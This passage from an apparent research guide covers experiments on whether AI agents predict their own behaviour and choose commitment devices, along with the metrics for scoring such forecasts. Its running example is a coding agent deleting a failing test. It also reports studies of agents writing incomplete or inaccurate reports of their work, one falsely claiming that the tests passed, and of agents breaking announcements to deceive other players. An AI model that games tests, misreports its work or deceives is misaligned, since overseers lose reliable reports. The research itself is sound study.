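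*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* reports an experiment that tested whether people would pay to commit to a choice or to keep it open. Following Marco Casari's 2009 study of precommitment and flexibility, it interprets demand for commitment as a sign of temptation and demand for flexibility as a sign of uncertainty. The 357 participants could have a $7 coffee voucher if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if they didn't. They could decide immediately, or a week later with more details about the website. When waiting cost $1, 14.4% waited, and when deciding immediately cost $1, 10% paid to commit to the $5 voucher.

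The paper interprets this as a preference for flexibility, but the difference between 17 people and 12 is too small to be conclusive. A more useful result is that, when deciding early cost $1, 29% paid it to commit immediately to the voucher that published their details. Fear of temptation can't explain that, since disclosure was supposed to be the temptation. They probably wanted to get the decision over with, and some of the 10% may have felt the same way.

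Zhang and Greiner (2020), in *Time Inconsistency, Sophistication, and Commitment*, adapted Casari's design to tailor each offer to a person's inconsistency. They asked 87 people how many weeks they would wait for a larger payment, once with the wait starting soon and once with it starting later. Someone who would wait up to four weeks in the first case and nine in the second will plan to wait six weeks for the larger payment, but take the smaller one when the time comes. Zhang and Greiner then offered to let people commit to their choice in advance. Between 16% and 31% of people with a measured inconsistency accepted when the offer was free, and between 3% and 7% when it cost $2. At most 7% accepted offers that only fined them for giving in.

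The oddest result came from offers with a bonus, in which people who bound themselves also got the money three days sooner. In theory, all of these people should accept such an offer, whether or not they foresee their own inconsistency, but only 44% to 55% did. Those who refused may have valued their freedom more than getting the money three days sooner, or the measured inconsistency may partly have been noise, in which case the offer bound some people to a payment they didn't want. Either way, half of the refusals that look like naivety in a simpler study might have another cause.

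Zhang and Greiner also tried to measure sophistication directly with a test of working memory, on the theory that foreseeing your own behaviour takes some thought. The scores did not help predict which inconsistent people would bind themselves. Working memory is a rough proxy for self-knowledge, so we learn more from this about the difficulty of measuring sophistication than about its effects. Still, the result is some reason not to assume that a more capable language model will make better choices about whether to bind itself.

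### Why people bind

Toussaert designed her experiment to find people who dislike temptation itself and would rather not have the story within reach, even though they expect to resist it. These people rank no access first, the free choice second and guaranteed reading last. Of her 120 participants, 43 gave this ranking, by far the most common among those who wanted to be bound. Only three ranked no access first but considered the free choice no better than guaranteed reading, as someone sure of giving in would.

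Of the 43, 42 guessed that a person with the same ranking would not read the story. The random draw left 27 of them free to choose, and one read it. Those most curious about the story would pay an average of 20 cents to have it out of reach, compared with 7 cents for the rest, but people who thought they were more likely to read it did not tend to offer more. About 32% of people with access to the story answered every prompt in the dull task correctly, compared with 52% of those without access, although the gap is only marginally significant once Toussaert controls for what each person had asked for.

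In the worked example, this amounts to adding a penalty c for having the patch available. Binding is then worth 6q(1 − s) − 4s + c, and the agent with a q of 0.05 should bind itself if c is more than 0.13. It is unclear whether anything like this penalty applies to a language model. But an available shortcut adds text to the model's context, which could distract it from the task even if the shortcut doesn't tempt it.

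Choosing a commitment can be a noisy sign of demand for self-control. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with 1,248 gym members, which Dean's notes describe in detail. Members could choose $80 with no conditions, or $80 only if they went to the gym more than a certain number of times in the next month. Between 32% and 64% took the conditional offer, depending on the number of visits. Between 27% and 34% took a second offer, which paid $80 only if they went *fewer* than that number of times. The paper reports that about half of the people who committed to more visits also committed to fewer, and that taking the offers had little to do with being time-inconsistent.

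Dean's explanation is that people compare the two options with some random error, so they sometimes pick the worse one. Such mistakes are most likely when the options are nearly equal in value. Suppose the coding agent's error follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with a scale of one point. The agent with a forecast q of 0.05 should decline to bind itself, but will do so 47% of the time. An agent that correctly forecasts a q of 0.4 will bind itself 85% of the time. An experimenter who saw only the 47% might report substantial demand for commitment in an agent that should decline it.

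**People can misjudge what binding will do.** In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) studied 913 people on low incomes in the Philippines. She offered a random half of them a savings account with regular instalments and a fine, which they set themselves, for missing them. About 27% took the account. Of those, 55% defaulted and paid a fine roughly equal to a day's wage, and more than half of the defaulters did so right after opening the account. The offer still raised average savings because the people who completed their plans saved much more. John's preferred explanation is that people knew they needed an incentive to save but underestimated how strong it had to be.

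The same can happen with a binding option that penalises the patch instead of removing it. If a fine of 1 point doesn't change the coding agent's behaviour, an agent with a q of 0.4 and an s of 0.1 that chooses this option loses an extra 0.46 points on average, even though it foresaw that it would have a problem.

John also found that the people who best understood their own inconsistency were less likely to open the account, though those among them who did open one chose larger fines and defaulted less. Similarly, when Carrera and colleagues gave people information that made them more aware of their time inconsistency, demand for the gym contracts fell. If awareness can lower demand for commitment, the number of agents that bind themselves is a poor measure of how many are sophisticated.

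When an experimenter explains a binding option, people may conclude that they are supposed to want it and choose it to please the experimenter. John had to consider whether the marketers who visited people at home had persuaded them to open her accounts. The worry is greater with language models, because developers train them to give users what they seem to be asking for, and an offer that appears in a prompt for no obvious reason looks like a suggestion.

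**A learned link between commitment and virtue.** Zhang and Greiner's questionnaire included hypothetical offers alongside the real ones. 52% of people said they would take a savings product that restricts them, 57% would make a bet with someone to exercise regularly, and 91% would make one to quit smoking. People with a measured present bias were no more likely to agree than anyone else. Far fewer people accepted the real offers, which concerned only the timing of payments. Quitting smoking is something people ought to want, and saying yes on a questionnaire commits them to nothing. Every offer to a language model is somewhat like those hypothetical offers. Models also learn from a great deal of text that treats keeping commitments as admirable, so a model may choose to bind itself because it has learned that this is good behavior, just as it has learned to be polite.

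### Controls for a test on models

The gym study suggests the most important control, which is to make the coding agent two separate offers, one to rule out the patch and one to rule out finishing. Ruling out finishing guarantees 4 points, while even the agent with a q of 0.4 earns 7.24 if it stays free. An agent that accepts both offers either prefers binding itself or is answering at random.

However, subtracting one take-up rate from the other doesn't fully remove the noise, because ruling out finishing is such a bad deal that even a noisy agent will mostly refuse it. With the same logistic error as before, the agent that accepts a harmless mistake 47% of the time would accept this one less than 1% of the time. The test therefore also needs a pointless offer that carries only a small loss. An example is an offer that deducts 0.13 points, the same loss as in the close case, for binding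 a later session that has no patch command anyway. An agent that accepts this offer as often as the real one isn't responding to its forecast.

| Offer | Value to an agent with a q of 0.05 | Value to an agent with a q of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out the patch, free, s = 0.1 | −0.13 | 1.76 |
| Rule out the patch for 1 point, s = 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.76 |
| Rule out the patch, free, s = 0.5 | −1.85 | −0.80 |
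| Rule out finishing, free, s = 0.1 | −5.13 | −3.24 |
| Rule out a patch that is unavailable anyway, for 0.13 points | −0.13 | −0.13 |

The third row tests whether the agent accounts for uncertainty. An agent that correctly estimates its q at 0.4 should stop binding itself once s passes 0.375. If its answers stay the same as s rises from 0.1 to 0.5, it may be responding to the word "commit" rather than to the decision.

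Experimenters should also vary the wording of the choice, because a model may react to particular words. Toussaert called her arrangements "Pre-Select No Learning", "Pre-Select Learning" and "Decide in Period 2" to avoid loaded words. For a model, one version might speak of keeping a promise, another of giving up control, and a third only of removing option B. If the model chooses to bind itself at very different rates under the first two, the experiment is measuring its reaction to promises and control. Swapping the order of the options and their letters controls for a model that favours whatever comes first. Toussaert also randomised the order and found no significant effect, but her result with people may not hold for models.

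The experimenter can also test whether an agent that declines to bind itself lacks a forecast of its own behaviour or has one and doesn't use it. The experimenter tells the agent its logged rate, for example that it handed over a needless patch in 40% of earlier sessions, and repeats the offer. An agent that declined out of naivety should now bind itself. If it still declines, ignorance of its own behaviour is no longer a good explanation. It may distrust the figure, or it may care less about finishing than the experimenter assumed when setting the points.

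## Scoring forecasts against what the agent does

Suppose the coding agent with the failing test has made its self-forecast, and the scaffold has logged what the agent did in many later sessions. How good the forecast was depends on what the experimenter wants to know, because a forecast can name the agent's usual choice and still be badly wrong about how often the agent makes it. A forecast can also get the overall frequency right without identifying which programs will lead the agent to delete the test.

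### Five scores

For each situation, let p be the forecast probability that the agent repairs the code and q the share of runs in which it does. Let y be the result of a single run, 1 for a repair and 0 for a deleted test. The sums below are over n situations, or over n runs if the formula contains y.

Accuracy suits forecasts that name a single choice, and answers the question "how often does the agent do what the forecast named?"

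accuracy = correct forecasts / all forecasts

It ignores the forecaster's confidence, so one that is 55% sure of "repair" gets the same credit as one that is 99% sure.

Mean absolute error answers "how far off is the forecast rate?"

mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ |p − q|

A forecast of 50% for an agent that repairs the code 70% of the time has an absolute error of 20 percentage points. Summing the errors with their signs, instead of their absolute values, gives the signed bias, which shows whether a model tends to overstate or understate a behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar report both measures because errors in opposite directions cancel in the signed bias.

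The Brier score compares a probability with single runs, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

A proper scoring rule measures how good a forecaster's probabilities are overall. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, so exaggerating can't improve it.

Calibration answers "when the forecaster says 70%, does it happen 70% of the time?" The experimenter groups the forecasts by their value. If group k has forecast value pₖ, contains a share wₖ of all forecasts and has an actual repair rate of qₖ, then

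calibration error = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)²

Correlation answers "are the forecasts higher where the behaviour is more common?" With p̄ and q̄ as the averages,

r = Σ(p − p̄)(q − q̄) / √[Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(q − q̄)²]

Correlation doesn't measure whether forecasts are too high or too low overall. Forecasts of 10%, 20% and 30% for actual rates of 60%, 70% and 80% have a correlation of 1 but a mean absolute error of 50 percentage points. If a forecaster always gives the same number, the correlation is undefined, and Blandfort and Pawar score it as zero.

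Correlating one model's forecasts with its behavior across situations shows whether it predicts more test deletion in the situations where it is more likely to delete tests. A correlation across models on one evaluation shows whether the models that predict more deletions also delete more tests, which could be true even if none of them could predict in which situations it would delete them.

### An agent that picks A in 70% of runs

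Take one situation in which a model picks option A in 70% of runs, so that the best single-choice forecast, "A", is right 70% of the time. For a probability forecast p, the expected Brier score is

q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the algebra. The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's error, and q(1 − q), here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, comes from the variation in the agent's choices.

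| Forecast probability of A | Forecaster's error | Agent's variation | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.70 |

If an agent chooses A in 70% of runs, a forecaster that is certain of A has the best possible accuracy but a worse Brier score than one that says 50–50. Absolute error computed from single runs would reverse the Brier ranking. The honest forecast of 0.7 would miss by 0.42 on average and the certain one by only 0.30, so a forecaster would do best by always claiming certainty. The experimenter therefore needs to compute absolute error against the agent's measured rate of choosing A.

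With several situations, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still know very little. Say the agent picks A 90% of the time in half of the situations and 50% of the time in the rest. A forecaster that always says 0.7 is calibrated, and its expected Brier score is 0.21. One that says 0.9 and 0.5 in the right places is also calibrated, and scores 0.17. The difference of 0.04 is called resolution, and it rewards telling the situations apart. In general,

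Brier score = calibration error − resolution + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

where ȳ is the overall rate of A. The last term depends only on the agent. As *PredictaBoard* (2025) points out, a forecaster that always states the overall rate gets exactly this score. For an agent that picks A 95% of the time it is 0.0475, so a Brier score of 0.05 would be excellent for one agent and slightly worse than a constant for another.

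Language models can have poor Brier scores even when they rank things well. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 judged how likely scientific hypotheses were to hold up. Without further training, they had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of 0.5. Their probabilities were skewed in one direction and took only a few distinct values. The models were forecasting research findings rather than their own behavior, but a self-forecast given as a percentage could easily have the same faults.

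### The noise ceiling, and why one run is not enough

The 70% limit on accuracy and the 0.21 limit on the Brier score are noise ceilings, though the Brier limit is strictly a floor because lower scores are better. Mean absolute error also has a limit, because the experimenter can only estimate q. A perfect forecast of 70% will miss the measured rate by an average of 11 points with ten runs and less than 4 points with a hundred.

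For a correlation, the limit depends on reliability, the share of the variation in measured rates that reflects real differences between situations rather than chance. An experimenter can estimate reliability by randomly splitting each situation's runs in half and correlating the two sets of rates. If the halves correlate at h, the full set of runs has a reliability of 2h/(1 + h), since more runs average out more of the chance variation.

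Measured rates with a reliability of R correlate with the true rates at √R, so even a forecaster who knew every true rate could expect no more than that. If the forecasts are noisy as well, the limit is

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of forecasts × reliability of behaviour)

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies this limit when comparing the scores neural networks give to images with people's ratings. If the forecasts have a reliability of 0.8 and the behaviour 0.5, the highest correlation to expect is √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63. An observed correlation of 0.4 would be nearly two thirds of that maximum.

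The table shows how repeated runs raise the limit, assuming that an agent's true rates average 70% across situations, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that the forecasts have no noise.

| Runs per situation | Reliability of measured rates | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

When each situation is run only once, noise can make even a model with perfect self-knowledge seem weak at predicting its own behavior. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate a ceiling for every model on every test, and drop the combinations of model and test with reliability below 0.5. They also drop nine combinations in which the model never misbehaved, because there was nothing to rank. In the remaining combinations, the models that saw the exact test questions typically reached only 27% of the ceiling, so noise doesn't explain their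 weak forecasts.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared what models said about themselves with how people rated their replies. The ratings had reliabilities of 0.31 to 0.62, so the highest correlations that could be expected ranged from 0.55 to 0.78. The observed correlation for wordiness was 0.40, which rises to 0.71 when corrected for noise. With only 25 models, however, the 95% interval around the 0.40 ran from −0.18 to 0.70, and the correction doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

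An experimenter can't use a noise estimate from another model. In *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of how models count things in images, the spread between repeated runs was thirteen times as large for the noisiest combination of model and prompt as for the steadiest. More runs also don't reduce every kind of variation. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined which problems a model improves on with further training. With 64 attempts per problem, sampling noise made up only 5% to 7% of the variation in the gains, but most of the rest differed from one training run to the next. A model's predictions about how its retrained successor will behave are subject to that kind of uncertainty, which running the current model more often can't reduce.

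### What a self-forecast has to beat

The simplest baseline is to always guess the most common answer. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time. Always guessing "even" is right 80% of the time without reading the sequence, and they count a self-forecast that does no better as a failure. When a single situation is repeated many times, this baseline is already at the noise ceiling, so a test of single-choice forecasts needs situations where the agent's usual choice differs from one to another.

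The average behaviour of other models shows how much of an agent's behaviour comes from the situation. If most models delete the test when the deadline is close, a forecaster can predict this agent well from knowledge of models in general. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's behaviour is specific to it as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between its rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the noise ceiling. The result was about 0.04 for factual knowledge, where models find the same subjects hard, and up to about 0.97 for tests of whether agents break a company's rules. A failed self-forecast on the knowledge test therefore reveals little, because almost none of the behaviour it tried to predict was specific to the model.

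This baseline uses measured behaviour that the forecasting model has never seen, so forecasting less accurately than it doesn't prove that the model lacks self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar also run a fairer test, which checks whether the self-forecast adds predictive information beyond the other models' average.

To make cross-prediction a fair comparison, Binder and colleagues train two models on the same records of the first one's behaviour, then ask both to predict what the first will do in new cases. They repeat this with the roles reversed, because otherwise the first model might predict better simply by being more capable. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes this as the standard test of privileged access.

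One baseline for the agent's forecasts is a classifier that sees only the prompt, a small statistical program that learns which features of the text go with which choice. If prompts that mention a deadline usually lead to deleted tests, the classifier will learn this pattern without any access to the agent's internal state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a task solvable from cues in the input can't demonstrate introspection, even if the experimenter derived the right answers from the model's internal activity.

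Here is an invented result for an agent that faces 100 programs, each with a failing test.

| Forecaster | What it has to go on | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The prompt, plus anything it knows about itself | 84 |
| Always "repair" | The agent's most common choice | 78 |
| Majority of other models | What five other models did with the same programs | 83 |
| Cross-prediction | The prompt, plus examples of the agent's past choices | 85 |
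| Prompt-only classifier | The words of the prompt, plus the same examples | 84 |

The agent could have reached 84% accuracy without self-knowledge. It would have got 78 programs right by always naming its usual choice, and the other rows show that outsiders can get the remaining six by reading the prompt or watching other models. Differences of a point or two are too small to be meaningful with only 100 programs. The agent may still know something about itself that this test didn't require.

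A test can also miss a real advantage. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares ways of predicting whether a model's answer will be correct, and on full test sets finds little or no benefit from using the model's own internal states. But models often succeed and fail on the same questions, and on those questions a record of one model predicts correctness as well as a record of another. The comparison is more informative on questions where the models' results differ. The section "Whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider can" covers the results of such comparisons.

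### Wrong forecasts, unstable choices and impossible plans

An agent's forecast can differ from its logged behavior for several reasons. If the agent forecasts that it will repair the code in 95% of runs but repairs it in 70% of each half of the runs, the forecast is wrong, and more runs will not close the gap.

When an agent's choice is unstable, a forecast can be wrong even though the forecaster made no mistake. The choice can change because of sampling or irrelevant text in the context. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put thousands of made-up words in front of exam questions and sampled 20 answers to each question with and without them. With the added words, GPT-5.4's average accuracy on one exam fell by 2 points, but it fell by 26 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions and rose on others.

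When the researchers split each model's answers into two halves, largely the same questions were affected in both, with an average correlation of 0.73. The correlation between different models was zero, so each model has its own weak spots, which can't be predicted from how other models behave. A forecast based on a clean description of the task could be wrong about the same task at the end of a long session, even if it is right about the clean task.

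An agent may also make a plan that it can't carry out. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested the simplest case by telling six models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. The probabilities ranged from 1% to 99%, and the models made each choice in a fresh conversation. When they reasoned first and the probabilities were unequal, they nearly always chose the more likely letter. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so every time, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. A model told to pick a letter two thirds of the time would therefore pick it almost every time.

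Foster then offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. They used it in almost every decision, and their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, which is about what perfect randomisation would produce with this many decisions. The models had understood the instruction but could not randomise accurately without the tool.

Foster's 50–50 condition shows how an average can hide the effect of option order. Gemini chose the named letter in 51% of replies, which looks almost perfect, but the rate was 35% when that letter came first in the prompt and 67% when it came second. In a separate game, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed option in all 1,440 replies to one version of the payoffs. Its overall rate for each option was still exactly 50%, because Foster listed each one first half the time. Experimenters should compute rates separately for each version of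 a prompt before averaging.

When models were shown their earlier choices, five of the six moved close to the right overall rate at 50–50, but they did so by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. When the target was one third, Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times in ten in 44 of 48 sequences, compared with about 12 expected from independent draws. A forecaster who saw the history could have predicted many individual choices that would look random from the stated probability alone.

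Suppose a model says it will pick A in 70% of sessions and then picks it every time. Its forecast is off by 30 points, yet its Brier score is 0.09, better than the 0.21 a perfect forecast would get for an agent that does pick A in 70% of sessions. The Brier score can therefore be interpreted only alongside the measured rate. The experimenter can test whether the model was unable to follow its plan by supplying the random-number tool and checking whether the gap between the forecast and the measured rate closes.

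A model that can draw random numbers won't necessarily do so. In the game, where the models had to work out their own strategy, Gemma 4 drew a random number in only 7% of decisions when the payoffs were unequal. In replies that Foster read closely, it calculated the right mix of options but then argued for just one. Foster's task also has no stakes and takes one step, so it shows only that these models can't randomise on request. Their behaviour does vary over long tasks, where they haven't been told how much to vary it.

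### Why the choice has to come from the log

Asking the agent what it did would be easier than reading its log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examines how far agents' own accounts can be trusted in 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. It compares the agent's stated plan, the scaffold's log of its actions and the agent's final report.

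The reports referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. But a model that read only the report could reconstruct little of the log, scoring 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match.

Agents abandoned an average of 28% of the steps they had planned. When an agent followed its plan, its report of what it did tended to match the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). An experimenter who scored forecasts against these reports would therefore tend to overrate the forecasts in sessions where the agent didn't follow its plan.

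The measure is coarse because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted everything into six types of action, such as reading and writing, and compared their order. They caution that this comparison doesn't show that reports are wrong about outcomes. An abandoned step doesn't necessarily show time inconsistency either, because agents learn as they work and developers can change their minds.

Other evidence suggests that agents' reports are more often incomplete than false. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared what coding agents changed on disk with what they said. In most of the 14 setups, the agent never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a reader could learn about 37 coding tasks. A model answered 52% of questions correctly from the agents' reports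 and 93% from the full record. The agents got 94% right when asked directly, so they had left out information they still had. But they answered with the session still in their context, which an agent in a new conversation wouldn't have.

The experimenter also needs a fixed rule for reading the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether the log supported claims in the reports, and checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67% of the claims, and the human reader accepted 36%. In one case the agent had reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the text of the test files. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. In the failing-test example, the experimenter can avoid such disagreements by deciding beforehand to count the test as deleted by the agent if it is missing from the files when the session ends.

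## How agents keep plans, promises and contracts

No published experiment seems to have asked a language model agent to predict whether it would choose a binding or a flexible option and then offered it the choice. Researchers have studied parts of this question separately, in tests of patience, promises and contracts. For an experiment that offers a binding option, the most important of these parts is whether models ever reverse their plans, because an agent that always follows its plans has no lapses to prevent.

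### Impatience and changed plans

Impatience is different from time inconsistency. Someone who takes $100 today over $120 next year, and said a year ago that they would, is very impatient but hasn't changed their plan.

An agent's choice alone doesn't show whether the agent had planned it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) gives the example of a walker who doesn't foresee that she will want to stop at a doughnut shop once she is close to it. An observer who sees only the stop can't tell that it was unplanned.

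Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, offered 16 models a choice between $100 now and a larger sum in a month, six months, a year or five years. They asked each question 20 times, swapped the order of the options in half the repeats, and let the models explain their reasoning. They then fitted an annual interest rate to each model's choices. Every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at least 0.8 on reliability, where 1 means the choices follow a single interest rate exactly. Adding a user's name to the prompt made little difference. Across six models and 36 names, differences between models explained 98% of the variation in the rates.

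The models answered consistently, but the prompt asked them to choose on behalf of a user, so the task was closer to giving financial advice than to waiting for a reward. An interest rate also measures impatience rather than time inconsistency, so a researcher looking for inconsistency has to compare the rates at different delays. An agent with present bias wants a premium for any delay, which works out to a very high annual rate over one month and a modest one over five years. Both agents in this table discount at a steady 5% a year, but one also has a β of 0.98.

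| Delay | Least the steady agent accepts instead of $100 now | Least the agent with β = 0.98 accepts | Annual rate the last figure implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $100.42 | $102.47 | 29% |
| 6 months | $102.53 | $104.62 | 9% |
| 1 year | $105.13 | $107.27 | 7% |
| 5 years | $128.40 | $131.02 | 5.4% |

Fish and colleagues cite earlier work by Mazeika and colleagues suggesting that models may discount hyperbolically, meaning that the implied discount rate falls as the delay grows. Even a clear pattern of this kind would be indirect evidence, because an agent that thinks 2% of promised payments never arrive would give exactly the same answers as the agent with a β of 0.98. If it later took the immediate money, it would have a good reason, since that payment would no longer be at risk of not arriving.

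A direct test is to record a model's plan and then observe its choice. In one session, the experimenter asks the model whether it will take $100 on 1 March next year or $102 on 1 April. In another, the experimenter gives the date as 1 March and makes the same offer. The experimenter needs to state in both prompts that the payments are certain. The agent with a β of 0.98 would plan to wait for the $102 but choose the $100 in the second session. The two sessions can run minutes apart because the passing of time doesn't change a model.

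Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, got much less consistent answers from some of their 12 models. They gave each model a numbered list of choices between small payments, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked for the number of the first question where it would choose the later payment. Grok-3 gave the same number in every trial, whatever role the prompt assigned it, while the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B were scattered. When the prompt told models to be future-oriented or present-oriented, only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini moved far in the instructed direction, and GPT-4o moved in the opposite direction.

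Those two are also the models that reason before they answer. The others had to answer immediately with only a number, which may explain part of the contrast with *EconEvals*. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini also chose later payments more often when told they were a finance minister, and earlier payments more often when the prompt described a national disaster. A model that responds to its prompt in this way can look time-inconsistent when it isn't. If the prompt for the later session mentions a crisis that the planning session didn't, that alone may make the choice differ from the plan.

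### Waiting for the marshmallow

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) imitates temptation more closely by adapting the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat immediately or wait for two. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite decides at each simulated minute whether to wait or eat. Eating earns one point and ends the run, while waiting about 20 minutes, until the end, earns two.

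In 19,200 runs, 12.5% of agents ate at the first decision, another 11.6% gave in later, and 75.9% waited to the end. Most of the temptation came from the roles assigned in the prompt. At any given minute, the odds of giving in were 66 times as high for agents playing a child as for those playing an adult, and agents told that they craved sweets were far more likely to give in than those told they were neutral. Nearly all agents without an assigned age or craving waited. Forcing agents to question themselves before deciding raised the odds of giving in by 42%.

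Manakina and colleagues didn't ask the agents for a plan beforehand, so an agent that ate immediately may never have intended to wait. But neither ordinary impatience nor present bias explains the agents that started waiting and gave in later. An agent that knows how long the wait is and is willing to start it should also be willing to finish it, because waiting becomes more attractive as the reward gets closer. With a β of 0.95 and a δ of 0.97 per minute, waiting 20 minutes for two points is worth 1.03 points at the start and 1.40 halfway through, while eating at either time is worth 1.

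Chance is a simpler explanation. If every agent that got past the first decision had a 0.75% chance of eating in each of the following 19 minutes, about as many would have given in as actually did. The real chances differed a lot between roles, and agents that could see what others did gave in slightly more often. In a longer task of 100 steps, a 0.75% chance per step would lead more than half of agents to slip at least once. An agent that expected this would have a reason to bind itself even without present bias.

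Agents can also have good reasons to change their plans. An agent that plans to fetch a mug from a cupboard should look elsewhere if the cupboard is empty. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) examines how far ahead an agent should commit to a plan before it acts and looks around again. Longer plans rely on guesses about what the agent can't yet see, while shorter plans require more calls to the model.

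Changes of mind during a single decision don't count as reversals either, because the model hasn't yet formed a plan it could abandon. These changes can happen late in the decision. In the grid experiment by Okcu and colleagues, even after the model had given a direction a probability above 0.9, its preference switched at least once more in about 9% of cases.

These studies show that language models can be impatient, that their patience can depend on the prompt, and that some models give in after waiting. They leave open whether models reverse their plans when they have learned nothing new. Before offering a model a binding option, an experimenter should therefore test whether it reverses its plans in the same task.

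### Public promises and private plans

A model's later account of its plan can't replace a record made at the time. In an example from *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks for the number, and the model gives one. Its answer depends on the whole conversation, including the new question, so the answer doesn't show that the model chose a number earlier.

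Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, avoided this problem by recording each agent's plan before it acted. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan, including the action it intended to take and what it would tell the others. The agents then announced their intended actions publicly, one after another. After seeing all the announcements, each agent chose its action in private. Agents did not have to do what they had announced. After each round, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted one another.

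The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke when all five ran on the same model.

| Game | What the players decide | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Order a cheap or an expensive dish when splitting the bill | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | Go to a bar that is fun only if under half of the group goes | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
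| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer, or hope that someone else does | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | How many fish to take from a lake that can collapse | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Public Goods | How many tokens to put into a shared pool | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | How much effort to make when the lowest effort sets the reward | 15.3% | 0% | 25.0% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest across these games, and how often a model broke its announcements also changed with experience. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma but only 6% in the second, mostly because the agents had begun to announce truthfully that they would order the expensive dish. They had not become more cooperative, since the group's earnings stayed at the level they reach when everyone orders that dish.

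A broken announcement doesn't have to hurt anyone either. Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish in this game and then ordered the cheap one, so all five earned more than the GPT-5.2 agents did. But when a single Llama agent played with four Claude agents, it earned an average of 0.02 per round and they earned 2.62. Its choices suggest it relied on the others' announcements that they would order the cheap dish, while they ordered the expensive one whatever it announced.

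For self-forecasts, an agent's private plan matters more than what it announces. A self-forecast fails when the agent does something other than what it privately expected, whether or not it made a promise. An agent commits a planned breach if it plans to order the expensive dish, promises to order the cheap one and then orders the expensive one. It has broken its word, but it predicted its own choice correctly.

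Shi and colleagues sort every case by whether the announcement matched the private plan and whether the action matched the announcement. In the three games with only two possible actions, adding up the categories with exactly one mismatch gives the share of actions that differed from the plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
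| El Farol Bar | 38.5% | 31.6% | 0% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 46.3% | 35.6% | 9.5% |

In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke nearly all of its promises but almost always followed its plan. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, it broke far fewer promises but departed from its plan nearly half the time. A researcher who used broken promises to measure poor self-prediction would rank the two games in the wrong order.

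The agents heard the others' announcements between planning and choosing, so their departures from plan aren't good evidence of time inconsistency. In the Diner's Dilemma, the announcements don't affect an agent's best choice, because the expensive dish brings $5 more enjoyment and adds only $1.20 to the agent's share of the bill, whatever the others order. In the other two games, the best choice depends on what the others do. Plans changed often only in those two games, as we would expect if the agents were responding to what they had heard. The agents were also asked in the planning prompt how they would react to the announcements, so some may have foreseen the change.

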